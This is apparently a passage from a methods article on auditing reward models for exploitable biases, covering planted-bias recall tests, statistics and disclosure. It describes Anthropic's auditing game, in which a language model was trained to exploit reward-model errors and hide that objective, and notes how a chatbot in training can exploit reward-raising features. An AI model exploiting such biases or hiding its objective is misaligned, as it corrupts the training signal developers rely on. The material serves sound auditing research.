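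The test probably overstates how well the search would find unusual biases. Reward models are well known for scoring openers, headers and lists highly, so a language model might propose these features without using the scores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the proposals don't depend strictly on what separates high scores from low ones. Running the same test with $b = 0$ would show how often the language model proposes these features anyway. Each point on their charts also comes from only ten attempts, and eight successes would be compatible with a true rate from 49% to 94%.

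The full search can miss biases that its first step would allow it to find. Wang and colleagues compared the three search configurations, apparently in fresh runs, and found validated features for six topics. Those topics did not include political opinions, where the main search had found the triple-space feature.

A longer list of biases to plant comes from an auditing game that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, trained a language model on documents that described these errors as real, and then trained it to exploit all but five of them. They left out the five to test whether the model would also exploit errors it had seen only in the documents. Auditors had to discover the model's hidden objective. *Diff Mining* (2026) reprints the list. One of the five errors left out is a preference for Spanish responses that contain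 a colour word. The list also includes biases against nullable types in the programming language Kotlin and against English loanwords in Hindi.

These errors were planted in a language model's beliefs about reward models, so the game doesn't measure how well reward-model audits work. But researchers can turn the list of errors into scores. Anthropic did something close to this in an open replication in December 2025. A classifier checked which errors each response exploited, and the reward depended on how many the classifier found. The replication used 51 errors and also held out five. Simple methods that used only the trained model's outputs failed to uncover its hidden objective.

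To calibrate a reward-model audit, one person would modify a real reward model to give bonuses for a random selection of these features, and another would run the whole audit without knowing which ones were selected. Comparing the altered model with the original, instead of with a judge, removes the biases that the two models share. The audit's recall is the share of planted features that appear in the final report. A reported feature is a false positive if it is neither planted nor closely related to a planted one. Wang and colleagues' search would probably miss both the Kotlin and Hindi errors, because none of its 20 topics involves either language.

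The auditors should set some planted features aside while they adjust their prompts and filters, since otherwise they may tune the audit to the features they planted. Five planted features are too few to estimate recall precisely, because finding four of them would be compatible with a recall from 38% to 96%.

In the running example, a researcher can plant effects in rater data by changing labels. If raters are indifferent to a feature, reversing the label in 10% of the comparisons it lost raises its expected win rate from 50% to 55%. With 2,000 comparisons and a Bonferroni correction for 200 features, the test should detect an effect of this size 79% of the time, so about 16 of 20 planted features should appear in the results. If only eight do, the researcher knows that something other than sample size caused the shortfall, such as an inaccurate annotator or a search that never proposed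 the missing features. The rule for choosing which labels to change must not use the annotator's marks, or the annotator's errors will not affect the result.

### Testing a fixed list instead

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids the search by testing 26 reward models on the same ten changes, chosen in advance. Five alter the prompt, for example with typos or an irrelevant web link. The other five alter the responses, for example by replacing words with synonyms or translating the text.

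For each pair of responses, they calculate the reward model's confidence in the better one before and after the change:

$$M = \sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}}), \qquad \Delta = M - M'.$$

A positive average $\Delta$ means that the change made the reward model less sure of the right answer. The p-value comes from randomly reversing the signs of the differences, as in the permutation tests described earlier. A version of the Benjamini–Hochberg method then corrects for testing ten changes, with a more lenient threshold for groups of changes in which more effects seem to be real. Zang and colleagues also require the effect size (the average $\Delta$ divided by the standard deviation of $\Delta$) to exceed a margin that the user chooses. This is a good safeguard in large samples, where even tiny effects can be statistically significant.

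On everyday chat prompts, translation significantly reduced the confidence of 22 of the 26 models, and synonyms did the same for 20. One of the 26 was the model that Wang and colleagues audited. Its confidence fell after translation (an effect size of 0.55), synonyms (0.45), typos (0.27) and web links (0.26), but extra spaces around punctuation in the prompt had no significant effect.

This audit could miss the triple-space bias even if its list included triple spaces in the responses, because Zang and colleagues change both responses in a pair. If triple spaces raise every score by 1.2, neither the difference between the two scores nor the reward model's confidence changes. Their method detects changes that disrupt the reward model's ranking, whereas Wang and colleagues detect features that raise a response's reward. A chatbot in training can directly exploit only the second kind of error,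 because it changes only its own response.

Zang and colleagues also trained chatbots with ten of the reward models, five with few weaknesses and five with many, in clean and in altered conditions. The rank correlation between a reward model's weakness and its chatbot's win rate in the altered conditions was −0.88. Picking models from the two extremes inflated this correlation. If the chatbots trained with the five weak reward models all had lower win rates than those trained with the five strong ones, but the order within each group was random, the correlation would still average −0.76. They also set the margin for this experiment at the largest effect that was not significant, so exceeding the margin is nearly the same criterion as being significant.

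With a fixed list, developers can repeat the same tests on every new model. A search can find features that nobody would have put on a list, such as triple spaces. Developers can combine the two by adding each confirmed search finding to the list.

### What an audit report should disclose

An audit should also report negative results. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches text datasets for surface features that predict the label, covers six subsets of the RewardBench 2 benchmark. It reports no significant features among 95 candidates in the subset on following precise instructions. It adds that the subset may contain no surface patterns, or only ones that the method can't express. Including this result and the number of candidates helps readers judge how thorough the search was.

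Wang and colleagues disclose more than most auditors. They print separate results for each rewriter for all 17 finalists, so readers can see that B17 depends on one rewriter and that B13 and B15 pass only when different rewriters supply the two halves of the evidence. The table lists what other auditors should disclose and why.

| What to disclose | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact reward model, judge, annotators and rewriters, with their prompts | One model may fill two roles, as GPT-5 mini did when it graded its own edits |
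| The number of candidates at every stage, and the reason for each manual removal | 6,400 proposals, 17 finalists and ten findings imply very different amounts of selection |
| The data behind each decision, and when anyone first opened the test set | A test on fresh data is valid only if those data influenced none of the choices |
| The number of independent prompts, responses or raters, as well as the number of rows | Three rewrites of 250 responses are not 750 independent observations |
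| The full test: its direction, how it combines rewriters, and the number used in the correction | B17's p-value is 0.088 or 0.010 depending on the correction |
| An estimate and interval for every finalist, including those that failed, for each rewriter separately | An average can hide the fact that one rewriter produced the whole effect |
| How often the feature was present before and after editing | For B17, the edits raised it only from 30% to 77% |
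| Results for each kind of prompt, including those with no findings | Triple spaces raise the score in some topics and lower it in others |
| The share of planted biases that the audit recovered, and the number of findings on shuffled data | Without these, nobody can tell what the audit misses or how often it gives false alarms |
| The code, the edited pairs and their individual scores | Other researchers can then apply a different test or correction |
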